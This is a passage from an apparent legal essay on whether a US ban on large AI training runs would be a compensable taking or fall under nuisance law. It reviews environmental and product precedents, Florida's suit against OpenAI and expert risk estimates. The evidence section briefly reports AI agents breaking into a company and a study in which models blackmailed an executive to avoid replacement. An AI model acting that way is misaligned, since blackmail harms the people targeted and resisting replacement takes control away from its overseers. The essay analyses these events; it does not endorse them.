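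Courts have disagreed about whether companies are liable in nuisance for harm from their products. Rhode Island's highest court threw out a nuisance verdict against makers of lead paint in 2008, partly because they no longer controlled the paint when it poisoned children. A California appeals court upheld liability for lead paint in 2017 because the companies had promoted it for use inside homes while knowing the danger. New Mexico won a $567 million nuisance order against Meta in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT*. For AI, these cases suggest that some courts will extend nuisance law to a modern product, usually after it has hurt many people and the seller has misled them about it.

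### Climate change in the Supreme Court

Climate suits are closer to AI in one respect, since the harm is global and much of it lies in the future. In *American Electric Power v. Connecticut* (2011), several states, New York City and some land trusts asked a federal court to cap the carbon dioxide emissions of five power companies, which together produced about a tenth of the emissions from human activity in the United States. The plaintiffs relied on federal common law, a small body of rules that federal judges have made for matters such as pollution that crosses state lines.

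The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against them unanimously. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg held that Congress had displaced any such claim by authorizing the Environmental Protection Agency to regulate the emissions under the Clean Air Act, whether or not the agency had set limits yet. She also thought an expert agency was better equipped than individual judges to set them. The Court did not decide whether the emissions were a nuisance or whether claims under state law could proceed.

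No federal statute regulates AI training as the Clean Air Act regulates carbon dioxide emissions, so the displacement rule in American Electric Power v. Connecticut would not bar a federal nuisance claim against a developer. The rest of the opinion is discouraging for the government, because a judge without scientific staff is no better placed to set a safe limit on computing power than on carbon dioxide.

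The question about state law is now before the U.S. Supreme Court in *Suncor Energy v. County Commissioners of Boulder County*. The city and county of Boulder, Colorado, sued ExxonMobil and Suncor in 2018 for public and private nuisance, among other wrongs (The Federalist, 2026). They want money for the costs of wildfires, floods and drought. Colorado's highest court let the case go ahead in 2025, and the companies asked the Supreme Court to rule that federal law bars it.

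The Court heard the case on 5 October 2026. It had not ruled by 20 November, according to *How 3 Pending Cases May Reshape State GHG Liability Rules* (Andrée, Christensen and Paul, 2026). Justice Samuel Alito is not taking part, so the eight remaining justices could split evenly, which would leave the Colorado decision standing.

Reports of the argument differed. Aspen Public Radio's *Supreme Court hears Boulder climate case* (2026) described the companies' position as gaining support among conservative justices, while *Supreme Court Justices Skeptical of Big Oil Bid* (2026), from the progressive outlet Common Dreams, described both conservative and liberal justices as sceptical of it. CBS News' *Supreme Court wrestles with energy companies' bid to block major climate-change lawsuit* quoted Justice Brett Kavanaugh as saying that four earlier decisions had already made interstate pollution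 a federal matter. Chief Justice John Roberts pointed out that state courts often hear cases about conduct elsewhere. Justice Elena Kagan compared the suit with those against tobacco and opioid companies. Several justices, including Ketanji Brown Jackson, doubted that the case was ready for the Court.

Much of the dispute is about whose law applies. National Law Review's *Suncor v. Boulder County* explains the companies' argument that only the state where pollution starts may apply its own law to it, and that Colorado is just where the harm occurs. A dangerous model trained in Texas would likewise threaten people in Colorado. If the companies win on this ground, a government defending an AI ban might have to prove a nuisance under the law of each state that has a data centre, and could succeed in one state and fail in another. Whatever the outcome, a *Lucas* case would probably start with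 the law of the state where the property is.

A win for Boulder would help the government less than it might seem. Boulder's lawyer told the justices that the suit only makes the companies pay for some of the damage and is not meant to reduce emissions. Boulder also accuses the companies of deceiving the public. To avoid paying for an AI ban, the government would have to show that a court could have stopped the training altogether, even if the developer had been completely honest about the risks.

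### Florida's suit against OpenAI

Florida has already called a leading AI product a public nuisance. Its Attorney General, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. Most of the complaint's ten claims concern deceptive marketing, negligence and defective design, and the last is public nuisance. Florida's definition is broad, and the complaint describes a public nuisance as any annoyance to the community or harm to public health.

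Uthmeier's nuisance claim is about people who use ChatGPT. He lists self-harm, violence, eating disorders, addiction and cognitive decline, especially among teenagers, and asks the court to find that marketing and distributing the chatbot in Florida is a nuisance. He raises extinction under defective design, arguing that OpenAI released ChatGPT although its leaders believed it could end humanity. Even there, he describes the suicides and violence as the more immediate danger.

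OpenAI moved the case to federal court, but a federal judge sent it back in September because she lacked jurisdiction, according to Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026). Later that month, Uthmeier asked the state court for something much closer to a ban on training. His motion would temporarily forbid OpenAI to develop any new model without safeguards and approval from independent outsiders, according to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026). The motion cites the Hugging Face attack. In it, Uthmeier also mocks executives who say they cannot slow down unless a government forces them, saying they have asked the government "to tie them to the mast".

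OpenAI replied that it had just paused training of its most capable models and would resume only when it was confident of additional safeguards. It also said that policy should apply to the whole industry. The court does not seem to have ruled on the motion yet. A later article, Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech*, still describes the motion as a request.

If the judge granted the order and higher courts upheld it, the government could cite it as proof that a court could stop AI development under existing law, as *Lucas* requires. The proof would be limited, because the order would rest on Florida's unusually broad definition and would allow training to continue with approved safeguards. If the judge refused because the catastrophe was too speculative, developers would quote the refusal in later takings cases. Officials who hope to avoid paying for a national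 ban have reason to want a stronger first case, because the nuisance claim in this one was written about teenagers and the request to halt development came almost four months later.

### Harm, social value and safeguards

The three factors that the U.S. Supreme Court listed in *Lucas* are similar to those in the *Restatement* but a little more specific. The first is the degree of harm posed by the claimant's own activities. No harm is greater than extinction, but this factor concerns the harm that the particular company's activities pose. A developer whose training run would slightly exceed 10^24 FLOP could point out that dozens of models of that size already exist and none has caused a catastrophe.

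Developers would cite medical research and productivity as evidence of AI training's social value. The government should reply that the ban leaves existing models running, so the court should count only what better models would add. That is the right comparison, but it may help the government less than it hopes. A slightly better model would add little value but probably also little danger, while a model that could cure major diseases might be the kind MIRI fears.

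The last factor is how easily the company, the government or the neighbours could avoid the harm. It favours the government in that ordinary people can do nothing to protect themselves from a superintelligence. But a judge could also ask whether something short of a ban would work. In his motion, Uthmeier assumes that outside safeguards and approval might be enough. MIRI's own draft lets companies train models using between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP with inspectors on site, and a developer would ask why the same inspectors could not watch a larger run.

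MIRI would answer that an inspector could not tell in advance when to order a halt. If the judge accepts this, only a ban avoids the harm. If the judge thinks developers can test a model at intervals during training and halt when it becomes dangerous, the ban goes further than nuisance law would. OpenAI's pause is evidence for both sides. It suggests that a company can stop training, at least for a while, without being ruined, but also that OpenAI expects better safeguards to make it safe to resume.

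### Lawful, open and encouraged

The government's biggest difficulty is that developers have trained AI models openly for years, which under *Lucas* is a sign that the common law allows it. Officials also encouraged the industry. In an executive order signed in December 2025, President Trump declared that AI companies "must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation", as quoted in the Hindustan Times article. California and New York have passed laws requiring safety measures and disclosure for the most advanced models, and such laws would make little sense if training those models were already a nuisance.

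Under the *Restatement*, conduct that a statute fully authorises is not a public nuisance, but a law requiring developers to be careful does not authorise them to endanger people. A president also cannot change a state's nuisance law by praising an industry.

It is also debatable whether AI training at this scale is a long-standing practice. Google's PaLM, one of the first models above MIRI's limit, was released in 2022 and took about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train. People had been building houses by the sea for centuries before South Carolina barred David Lucas from doing so. Four years gives a court little basis for inferring that the common law has accepted a practice, particularly when the largest training runs keep growing.

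The government could also rely on Scalia's allowance for new knowledge, because the agents' break-ins happened after the December 2025 order. Before 2026, a judge might have thought it was science fiction for a large group of AI agents to organise an attack on an outside company. A government that changed its mind because of the Hugging Face attack would have a respectable explanation for having encouraged the industry earlier.

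The government would still have to explain which activity the new knowledge shows to be a nuisance. OpenAI and Anthropic would argue that the break-ins gave them a reason to build better test environments but not to stop training. The government would then need witnesses to say how much more likely the break-ins make a catastrophe, and the companies would call their own.

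## How probable a harm must be before the law calls it a nuisance

Most American courts will stop an activity that has not yet hurt anyone only if the harm is close to certain, or at least highly probable. Lawyers call such an activity an anticipatory nuisance. Few researchers think extinction from AI is that likely, so the government would probably lose under this rule. Its lawyers would turn to a smaller group of decisions in which judges accepted a lower probability because the possible harm was so severe.

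### Sewage, hogs and jet fuel

In 1900 Chicago opened a canal that carried its sewage away from Lake Michigan and through several rivers into the Mississippi above St Louis. Missouri asked the U.S. Supreme Court to stop the discharge, claiming that the sewage was spreading typhoid.

In *Missouri v. Illinois* (1906), Missouri had to prove that typhoid germs could survive a journey of more than 350 miles. The two states' experts disagreed about how long the germs lived in river water. Experimenters put barrels of harmless bacteria into the canal and later found a few of them at St Louis, but these were hardier than typhoid germs. Towns in Missouri were also putting sewage into the rivers. Justice Holmes wrote that the case depended on "an inference of the unseen" and dismissed it. He thought a dispute like this should be "of serious magnitude, clearly and fully proved" before the Court stepped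 in.

The decision is a warning to a government that relies on contested science, though the comparison with an AI case is imperfect. Holmes was especially cautious because one state was suing another. Missouri also claimed that people were already dying. But everyone in 1906 agreed that typhoid killed people, while the parties in an AI case would dispute whether AI could do so.

State courts use different tests for how probable a harm must be, and Blumm collects many of them in *A Dozen Landmark Nuisance Cases* (2020). A Tennessee court required an imminent and certain injury, West Virginia's highest court required conclusive evidence of an imminent danger, and an Arizona court asked for a high probability. A Michigan court would not act on "a bare possibility of nuisance".

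Iowa's rule poses a particular obstacle to an AI case. Teel's *Not in My Neighborhood* (2007), an article about large hog farms, explains that an Iowa court may forbid a planned use only if a nuisance will necessarily result from it. If the nuisance depends on how the owner runs the business, the neighbours have to wait until it occurs. A judge may consider that a landfill will sit above groundwater but may not assume that its operator will be careless. A developer would say that whether a model causes harm depends on how well the company trains and contains it. MIRI would answer that nobody knows a careful way to build superintelligence, so the harm doesn't depend on whether the developer is careless.

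Neighbours sometimes win nuisance cases before any harm has happened. In *Nickels v. Burnett* (2003), an Illinois court blocked the construction of an 8,000-hog farm. The neighbours had submitted expert statements and published articles on smells, health and land prices. Their experts could describe the effects of other large hog farms, whereas there are no earlier superintelligences to use as evidence.

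Property owners who objected to jet fuel storage at a California airport did worse. According to LexPlug's *Koll-Irvine Center Property Owners Ass'n v. County of Orange*, fear of a future disaster is not a private nuisance in California without physical damage or interference with a specific property right, even if it causes financial loss. That rule concerns private owners, so it would not stop a public official from bringing a public nuisance case.

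Blumm suspects that some courts prefer to wait because they assume victims can get compensation afterwards. That is usually sensible, but nobody could get compensation after extinction. This is probably the government's best argument against applying the ordinary rule to AI.

A court may even let a proven nuisance continue. In *Boomer v. Atlantic Cement Co.* (1970), New York's highest court refused to close a cement plant that was damaging nearby property, and made the company pay permanent damages instead, because the plant represented an investment of more than $45 million and employed over 300 people. Developers would cite *Boomer* to argue that a court would not have stopped their training either. But the court could leave the plant open only because money was an adequate remedy.

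### The landfill at Wilsonville

The government's best nuisance case concerns a chemical dump in Illinois. In 1977 a company that later became part of SCA Services opened a 130-acre landfill in and beside the village of Wilsonville. The company buried cyanide, arsenic, mercury and PCBs (toxic chemicals from electrical equipment) in trenches above an abandoned coal mine.

A mining expert testified that the ground would sink and crack, letting the chemicals into the groundwater. On a nearby farm he had poured green dye into a crack, and within 25 minutes the dye came out in a trench ten feet away. Two scientists thought the buried chemicals might mix and cause fires or explosions, although one conceded that he could not write out the precise reaction. The company's experts disputed nearly all of this. After a 104-day trial, the judge closed the site and ordered the company to dig everything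 up.

The state's appellate court upheld the order in 1979 without requiring that the harm be certain. It relied on a comment about threatened wrongs in the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*. According to this comment, the more serious a threatened harm is, the less justified a court is in risking it by calling it too remote.

In *Village of Wilsonville v. SCA Services* (1981), the Illinois Supreme Court upheld the order on more cautious grounds. It agreed with the company that there must be a dangerous probability of harm, and it found it "highly probable" that the chemicals would escape. Blumm credits the supreme court with the idea that the graver the harm, the less probable it needs to be, but the passages he cites come from the appellate court's opinion.

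Justice Howard Ryan did endorse that idea in a separate opinion, which LexPlug's *The Village of Wilsonville et al. v. SCA Services, Inc* summarises. He agreed that the harm was highly probable, but he would have closed the site on a much lower probability because the chemicals were so dangerous. He thought that otherwise an extremely hazardous business could keep operating until a community was on the edge of disaster. Ryan wrote only for himself, so no court has to follow his opinion.

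Oklahoma's highest court came close to his view when it blocked another landfill in *Sharp v. 251st Street Landfill* (1991). Teel takes the case to mean that a plaintiff hardly needs to show that harm is likely if the possible harm is grave enough. That reading seems too strong, because the court still found a reasonable probability that the landfill would pollute local groundwater.

The facts at Wilsonville were also unusually bad for the company, SCA. Drums arrived leaking, trucks spilled toxic liquids on the main street, and villagers complained of fumes that burned their eyes. SCA did not dispute on appeal that the spills, smells and dust were already interfering with its neighbours, so only the worst damage was still in the future. A training run inside a data centre usually doesn't interfere with its neighbours in these ways.

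The supreme court may have been more flexible about probability than its wording suggests. The two scientists had testified only that fires and explosions were "entirely possible", and the court found their opinions at least as plausible as the company's experts'. The evidence of sinking ground and porous soil was firmer. A judge who wanted to find AI training a nuisance might be equally flexible, but a government lawyer could not rely on that.

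Two other parts of the decision would be useful in a takings case. SCA had obtained 185 state permits for its waste by the first day of trial, but the court gave the state's approval little weight because officials had relied on SCA's own inaccurate data. SCA also argued that a sudden change in nuisance law was depriving it of its property. The court answered that the principles it was applying were neither new nor unpredictable. To rely on the nuisance exception for a ban on AI training, the government would need a judge to find much the same about the principles supporting the ban.

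### Asbestos and lead

Lawyers often cite two federal decisions from the 1970s alongside *Wilsonville*. In both, judges let the government act against a harm that nobody could prove would happen, but they did so largely by interpreting statutes.

Reserve Mining Company processed iron ore on the Minnesota shore of Lake Superior and dumped about 67,000 tons of waste rock into the lake every day. Asbestos-like fibres from the waste got into Duluth's drinking water. In *United States v. Reserve Mining Company*, the trial judge found a serious health hazard but thought its scope impossible to quantify, partly because asbestos diseases take 15 to 20 years to appear. In 1974 he ordered the plant to close, but appeal judges soon suspended the order.

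In *Reserve Mining Co. v. EPA* (1975), the Eighth Circuit could not find that harm was more likely than not, but it still required the company to stop dumping waste in a lake because the potential threat to public health was grave enough for a court to act on. According to Resources' *Compromise on Taconite*, the danger was neither imminent nor certain, so it did not justify immediately closing a plant that produced 12 per cent of the country's iron ore. The company could move its waste to a site on land. It had until 15 April 1980 to stop using the lake, as the Minnesota court recounted in *Reserve Mining Co. v. Minnesota Pollution Control Agency*.

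The plaintiffs had alleged a public nuisance, among other claims, but the Eighth Circuit took its lower threshold for the water pollution from a federal statute on discharges "endangering" health, which it read as covering potential harm. A judge deciding an AI case under ordinary nuisance law would have no such statute to rely on. The company also got five years and a way to stay in business. An AI developer would argue that the equivalent is a deadline for better safeguards.

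*Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* concerned the Clean Air Act rather than nuisance law. The Act let the Environmental Protection Agency regulate fuel additives whose emissions "will endanger" public health. The agency ordered reductions in the lead content of petrol after finding a significant risk of harm, and the D.C. Circuit upheld its rules by five votes to four in 1976. Judge J. Skelly Wright treated danger as a combination of probability and severity, so a smaller chance of a greater harm could be enough. He was deciding how much certainty the Act required, and he deferred heavily to the agency's reading of it.

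*Lucas* leaves little room for that kind of deference. If Congress created an AI safety agency, the agency's lawyers could cite *Ethyl* to argue that its rules are valid, though less confidently since 2024, when the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. Even if a court upheld a rule, the government might still owe compensation.

In the *Benzene Case* (1980), about a cancer-causing chemical in workplaces, Justice Stevens wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water would plainly be insignificant, but a reasonable person might well act on a one-in-a-thousand chance of death from regularly breathing petrol fumes. The regulator had to show that there was more likely than not a significant risk, but it did not have to show that workers would more likely than not die.

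In an article on hazardous waste, Trilling reads the *Benzene Case*, *Reserve Mining* and *Ethyl* together as allowing the government to regulate potential harm. A judge who borrowed Stevens's distinction in a nuisance case would require the government to show that a training run created a risk of, say, one in a thousand, which is much easier than proving that it would probably kill everyone. A federal court later went further and accepted a risk of nuclear proliferation without any estimate of its probability.

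### Three estimates under two rules

Expert estimates of the probability to use in these rules vary widely. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace and colleagues asked researchers who had published at leading AI venues how likely AI was to cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, within a hundred years. The median answer was 5 per cent.

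For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg and colleagues brought together 22 experts and skilled forecasters with opposing views. The median sceptic gave a 0.12 per cent chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the median worried participant gave 20 per cent. Because the group was small and the researchers chose people who disagreed, these estimates show the range of informed opinion better than its centre.

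Suppose a ban would cost $5 trillion and remove the whole risk. At $10 million per life, a little less than some federal agencies use to assess safety rules, the loss of eight billion people would come to $80,000 trillion, not counting future generations.

| Chance of extinction | Is harm more likely than not? | Expected loss, whole world | Expected loss, Americans only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12% | No | $96 trillion | $4 trillion |
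| 5% | No | $4,000 trillion | $170 trillion |
| 20% | No | $16,000 trillion | $680 trillion |

All three estimates lead to the same outcome under a given legal rule, even though the worried group's is more than 160 times the sceptics'. The government loses if it has to show that extinction is more likely than not. It wins if the judge multiplies the probability of extinction by the loss to the whole world and compares the result with the cost of the ban.

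At the sceptics' estimate of the risk, the ban could cost more than it saves only if the judge changes the other assumptions. If the judge counts only American lives, the expected loss falls to $4 trillion, slightly less than the ban costs. If the judge counts everyone but thinks the ban would remove only a tenth of the risk, the expected benefit is still $9.6 trillion, which is more than the ban costs. If all lives count and the ban is fully effective, the benefit covers the cost as long as the chance of the harm is at least about one in 16,000.

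These estimates are about AI in general, but a judge applying *Lucas* has to consider the claimant's own activities. Suppose a company claims $5 billion for a single cancelled training run. By the same arithmetic, the government would win if that run had a one-in-16-million chance of leading to extinction, but nobody can distinguish a run with that chance from a safe one.

### Why multiplying is not enough

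A judge who decided nuisance cases only by multiplying the probability of a harm by its size could forbid almost anything. For example, someone might sue the owner of a radio transmitter because its signals could attract hostile aliens. If the judge puts the probability at one in a billion, the expected loss is $80 million, which may well be more than the transmitter is worth. The owner could reply that the transmitter has the same chance of detecting an asteroid in time for people to deflect it, so switching it off would be just as bad. Both probabilities are made up, and the judge can't tell from the calculation which one to believe.

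Philosophers call a related problem Pascal's mugging. In it, an imaginary unarmed robber promises his victim an enormous reward for handing over a wallet. If the reward is big enough, even a tiny chance that he is telling the truth seems to justify paying him.

The objection to the order against the transmitter also applies to an AI ban, because the ban might delay a medicine that would have stopped a terrible pandemic. *Litigating Catastrophe*, a California Law Review article that names unaligned AI among the threats to humanity, argues that litigation can make catastrophic risk worse under some conditions. The judge would therefore have to consider catastrophes on both sides of the case, and would have no more reason to trust one side's tiny probabilities than the other's.

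A court can avoid this problem by refusing to multiply the probability of harm by the size of the loss until the government has proved by ordinary evidence that the danger is real. The government should have to explain how the harm would happen, support the main steps with observations or tested science, and base its probability on something other than the size of the loss. The witnesses at Wilsonville could point to the mine, the cracks and the rusting drums, but nobody could offer similar evidence for the aliens.

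A judge might also set a minimum probability. Stevens's one in a thousand is an obvious candidate, although he was writing about a danger to individuals. Even the sceptics' 0.12 per cent is slightly above it, though that estimate is for AI as a whole. Ignoring a one-in-two-thousand chance of killing everyone is hard to defend morally. The better argument for a minimum is that judges cannot reliably tell smaller probabilities apart, so without a minimum they would be deciding cases on numbers nobody can check.

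### Black holes in a Hawaii courtroom

In March 2008 Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner sued in federal court in Hawaii to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that CERN, the European physics laboratory, was about to switch on near Geneva. They feared it might create tiny black holes that would grow and swallow the Earth. They argued that the American agencies that had helped pay for the collider should first have studied its environmental effects, but they did not bring a nuisance claim against CERN.

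Judge Helen Gillmor dismissed *Sancho v. Department of Energy* in September 2008. She held that the environmental statute did not apply because the United States had contributed $531 million, less than a tenth of the collider's cost, and did not control the project. She did not decide whether the collider was dangerous. The Ninth Circuit affirmed in 2010, partly because Wagner's fear was too speculative to give him standing, the legal right to bring the case.

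A developer that has lost money would clearly have standing to bring a takings case. But its lawyers would still want to quote a federal appeals court that called fear of the planet's destruction speculative.

Applying the collider precedent to superintelligence would stretch it. Physicists had strong evidence that the collider was safe, because cosmic rays have struck the Earth and other bodies at higher energies for billions of years without destroying them. There is no comparable evidence for superintelligence, so confidence in the collider's safety is no guide to whether superintelligence is safe.

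In *The Black Hole Case* (2009), the law professor Eric Johnson criticised the idea that judges should keep out of such disputes because the science is too hard. He accepted that a judge cannot settle a question in theoretical physics, and he thought that ordinary cost-benefit analysis fails when one of the possible harms is the end of the world. He suggested that judges instead examine how the experts had concluded that the machine was safe. A judge can ask whether the underlying theory is settled, whether anyone did the work carelessly, and whether the experts had a personal stake in the answer or were inclined to believe one another too easily.

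Johnson found some reason for concern in CERN's case, where the experts' arguments for safety had changed over the years. At first physicists said the collider could not produce black holes, and later they said any black holes would evaporate.

Johnson's questions are even harder for AI developers to answer. Researchers do not fully understand why large models behave as they do, and the people who test the models most closely often work for companies that want to sell them. The government's witnesses would face similar questions, because some work for organisations that raise money to prevent AI disasters and many belong to the same small professional circle. A judge who took Johnson's advice might reasonably distrust both sides.

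### Healthy trees in Florida

Florida's courts have decided who pays when officials act on a suspicion. Citrus canker is a bacterial disease that blemishes fruit and makes it drop early. After an outbreak in 1984, the state burned healthy young trees at nurseries that had received stock from a nursery where officials had diagnosed canker. By the time scientists concluded that the nursery outbreak was a different, milder infection, officials had destroyed millions of trees.

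In *Department of Agriculture v. Mid-Florida Growers* (1988), the Florida Supreme Court held that the state had to pay for the healthy trees it burned. The court accepted that the state could burn them as a precaution, but thought that doing so benefited the citrus industry, whereas burning diseased trees would have prevented a harm.

A second campaign began after inspectors found canker near Miami in 1995. The state eventually destroyed every citrus tree within 1,900 feet of an infected one, including trees in people's gardens. The state's highest court upheld the rule in 2004 but did not settle how much the state owed. A jury later awarded about $11.5 million for more than 130,000 residential trees in Broward County, and an appeals court affirmed the award in 2010.

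The distance came from research in which 95 per cent of new infections occurred within 1,900 feet of a diseased tree. A circle of that size would catch nearly all the infections spreading from the tree, but most of the trees in it might not be infected. MIRI's computing limit has the same weakness, because it could catch nearly all dangerous AI development even if most of the development it covers is not dangerous.

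A developer would therefore argue that the government may forbid suspicious training runs but must compensate developers for banning harmless ones. This argument is fair, but the Florida precedents support it less than they seem to. Florida's judges applied state law, and the U.S. Supreme Court had let Virginia destroy Miller's cedars without paying for the lost property value. Florida also destroyed the trees, whereas a training ban leaves the company with its chips. The comparison would be closest if officials erased a half-trained model that nobody had shown to be dangerous.

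### The evidence a court would hear now

The government would probably begin with the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts produced under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. It discusses scenarios in which people permanently lose control of AI systems. The experts disagree about how likely this is, and they did not think the systems of early 2026 were capable enough to cause it. But they saw progress in the relevant abilities, and they warned that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which makes the tests less reliable.

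Developers would cite the report's passage on current systems. The government would respond that the report came out in February, months before the agents' break-ins that summer. Both would be right, but the report would not give the judge a numerical probability of harm.

Laboratory tests supply some of the missing steps. *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), a study by Anthropic, tested 16 models from several companies in invented office scenarios. Some models tried to blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced, without being told to. The researchers had designed the scenarios to leave the models few other options, and they knew of no such case in real use. Together with the break-ins, these tests are decent evidence that models may act against their operators' wishes. They are much weaker evidence that a model could overpower everyone who tried to stop it, which extinction would also require.

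The developers' own statements would be more embarrassing. In 2023 Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a statement calling reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. The rules of evidence generally let one party use what the other party's officers have said on its behalf, so the judge would almost certainly hear about the statement. Altman's 2015 remark about the greatest threat to humanity is less useful against OpenAI, because he wrote it before the company existed.

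People are usually somewhat more believable when they say things that could hurt their own business. Developers would answer that their executives were urging caution, not testifying that any particular training run would be dangerous. Some critics also suspect that the warnings are a kind of advertising, because saying a product might end the world implies that it is powerful. A judge could give the statements real weight in deciding whether the companies expected regulation, but less in deciding whether they were right about the danger.

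The developer's lawyers would object to the surveys. An expert's testimony in federal court must rest on sufficient facts and reliable methods, and no one has a record of predicting extinctions. Small changes in wording also affect the results. When Grace and colleagues asked specifically about humans being unable to control advanced AI, the median rose from 5 to 10 per cent. The surveys do show that many informed people take the danger seriously, and a judge sitting without a jury might admit them as proof of that, but they don't establish the probability of harm from this developer's run.

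The developer would also have distinguished witnesses. Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's best-known prize, with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. Both of them warn of extinction from AI, but LeCun has long dismissed that fear. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will spread through the economy over decades, and that people can keep it under control with the methods they use for other technologies. The government would cross-examine them about how quickly AI systems had improved since they wrote the paper.

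A judge who heard all this could reasonably find that continued AI development poses a real risk of extinction, but would have much more difficulty finding that any one training run was highly likely to cause it. So the government could meet a test like Ryan's, at least for training well beyond today's largest models, but not the test that the Illinois Supreme Court applied to the landfill.

### Who has to prove it

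*Lucas* puts the burden of proving the nuisance exception on the government. If the judge remains undecided after hearing the witnesses, the exception fails, and a developer that has proved a total loss receives compensation without having to prove that its training was safe.

According to the Environmental Law Reporter (1974), environmentalists in the Reserve Mining case argued that plaintiffs should only have to make a basic case that an activity seriously threatens public health, and that the defendant should then have to prove its product safe. They reasoned that the side with better access to information should bear the greater burden of proof.

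This argument fits AI fairly well, because developers hold the training records and internal test results. But requiring developers to prove safety would be hard to reconcile with *Lucas*, and it would decide most cases against them, since nobody can prove that a model is safe before it exists. Under ordinary procedure, a judge can already address much of the unfairness of one side holding the evidence by ordering the company to hand over its records before trial.

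What the government must prove would also depend on which state the data centre is in. An Oklahoma judge could weigh the gravity of the harm against the value of the training and accept a reasonable probability of harm. In Tennessee, where xAI has built a very large data centre in Memphis, the government would have to deal with a precedent that requires an imminent and certain injury, and no survey of AI researchers comes close to showing one.

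## The 1977 halt to nuclear fuel reprocessing

In *Allied-General Nuclear Services v. United States* (1988), the Federal Circuit denied compensation for a plant at Barnwell, South Carolina, that would have recovered plutonium from used reactor fuel. President Jimmy Carter had kept the plant closed for fear of spreading nuclear weapons. The court denied compensation even though nobody had estimated how likely the feared disaster was. The case is probably the closest precedent for a ban on AI training. It also matters more than a state court's ruling about a landfill, because the Federal Circuit would hear a developer's appeal.

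### Why separated plutonium was feared

Most American reactors run on uranium that is about 3 per cent uranium-235, the kind that splits easily. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, some of which turns into plutonium while the reactor runs. When the fuel is spent, a reprocessing plant can separate the plutonium and leftover uranium from the radioactive waste to make new fuel.

Fresh reactor fuel is too dilute for a bomb, and the plutonium in spent fuel is mixed with waste so radioactive that a thief could hardly handle it. Reprocessing removes that protection by separating the plutonium from the waste, and a few kilograms of separated plutonium are enough for a weapon. In 1974 India tested its first atomic device, using plutonium from a reprocessing plant. Within a few years the French and West German nuclear industries were negotiating to sell the technology to Brazil and Pakistan.

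### From permit to lawsuit

Congress first let private companies possess nuclear material in 1954, and only with a licence. The Atomic Energy Act of that year required a company to get a permit to build a nuclear plant and then a separate licence to operate it. The Atomic Energy Commission, whose licensing role passed to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 1975, could not issue a licence that it thought would be "inimical to the common defense and security".

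Allied-General got its construction permit in December 1970 and started building two months later. In July 1971 a court struck down many of the Commission's environmental rules, which meant a new review. The company asked to keep building during the review, and in November the Commission let it continue "at their own risk".

Officials had wanted the plant built. Judge Yannello wrote in *Allied-General Nuclear Services v. United States* that they helped provide land from a neighbouring federal nuclear site and gave a predecessor of the company a contract to run a federal plant in Idaho so that it could gain experience. For the purposes of the case, the government accepted that its encouragement amounted to "inducement".

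Official support faded after the Indian test. President Gerald Ford said in October 1976 that the country should pursue reprocessing only if it fit its international aims. In April 1977 Carter announced that he would "defer indefinitely" the commercial recycling of plutonium. The Commission ended most of the licensing proceedings that December, when Barnwell was nearly complete. It promised to reconsider after two studies of other ways to handle nuclear fuel.

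The Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit upheld this pause in 1979, but warned that the Commission could not leave applications undecided forever. The studies came out in 1980 and did not change Carter's mind. When the Commission then invited comments on reopening the proceedings, Allied-General, which was trying to sell the plant to the government, asked only for more time.

President Ronald Reagan lifted the ban in October 1981, but the Commission did not restart the proceedings, and Allied-General never asked it to. The Energy Department had spent about $100 million on research at the plant since 1977, but Barnwell never operated commercially. Allied-General sued for $500 million in March 1983.

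### Public safety and the missing licence

Yannello ruled for the government. He thought the claim was premature because the Commission had never refused a licence, and that it would have failed anyway because Allied-General had built the plant under a law that allowed the Commission to refuse one. He compared the company to makers of diet foods, who profit from an artificial sweetener while regulators consider it safe and bear the loss if scientists link it to cancer.

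The claim was found premature, and an AI developer might face the same objection if it sued without first applying for an exception, which MIRI's draft allows above its computing limit.

The Federal Circuit rejected Allied-General's claim outright in February 1988. The court's two grounds appear in *Allied-General Nuclear Services, et al., Petitioners v. United States of America* (1988), the Department of Justice's brief opposing a further appeal.

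One ground was public safety. The court relied on *Keystone*, decided the year before, and held that nobody has a protected right to use property in a way that is "injurious to the safety of the general public". It called this rule "dispositive". Carter had treated reprocessing at Barnwell as a threat to the country's defence, so in the court's view stopping it took nothing from the owners.

The court's other ground was the licensing law. Allied-General had chosen to build a plant that it could not run without a licence, knowing that the Commission had to consider national security. The company objected that nobody had foreseen this use of the power. The court replied that the government had not promised, with a technology so new and frightening, to ignore "some new ground of hesitation just because it was not originally foreseen". Officials had been "jawboning" but had never guaranteed a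 licence.

Allied-General then asked the Supreme Court to hear the case, mainly attacking the public-safety ground. The government's lawyers began with the licensing law and spent most of their argument on it. They also defended the public-safety ground, citing *Mugler* and *Keystone*, but said the justices did not need to consider it because the licensing law was enough to decide the case. Relying mainly on the licensing law was probably prudent, since *Keystone* had been a five-to-four decision. The Supreme Court declined to take the case.

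The government's brief relied heavily on *Power Reactor Development Co. v. International Union of Electrical Workers* (1961), in which unions had challenged a permit to build a reactor near Detroit. The Supreme Court upheld the permit and stressed that the builder had no assurance of a licence to operate, so that "all its funds may go for naught". The remark helped the company in 1961, because it meant the permit had not committed the Commission to anything, but in 1988 the government used it against Allied-General. According to the Department of Justice, Congress had passed the 1954 Act despite warnings from witnesses that a company might spend a fortune on a plant and then be unable to run it.

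Government lawyers defending an AI ban would have no licensing law to put first, so they would have to rely on public safety.

### The company that lost its customer

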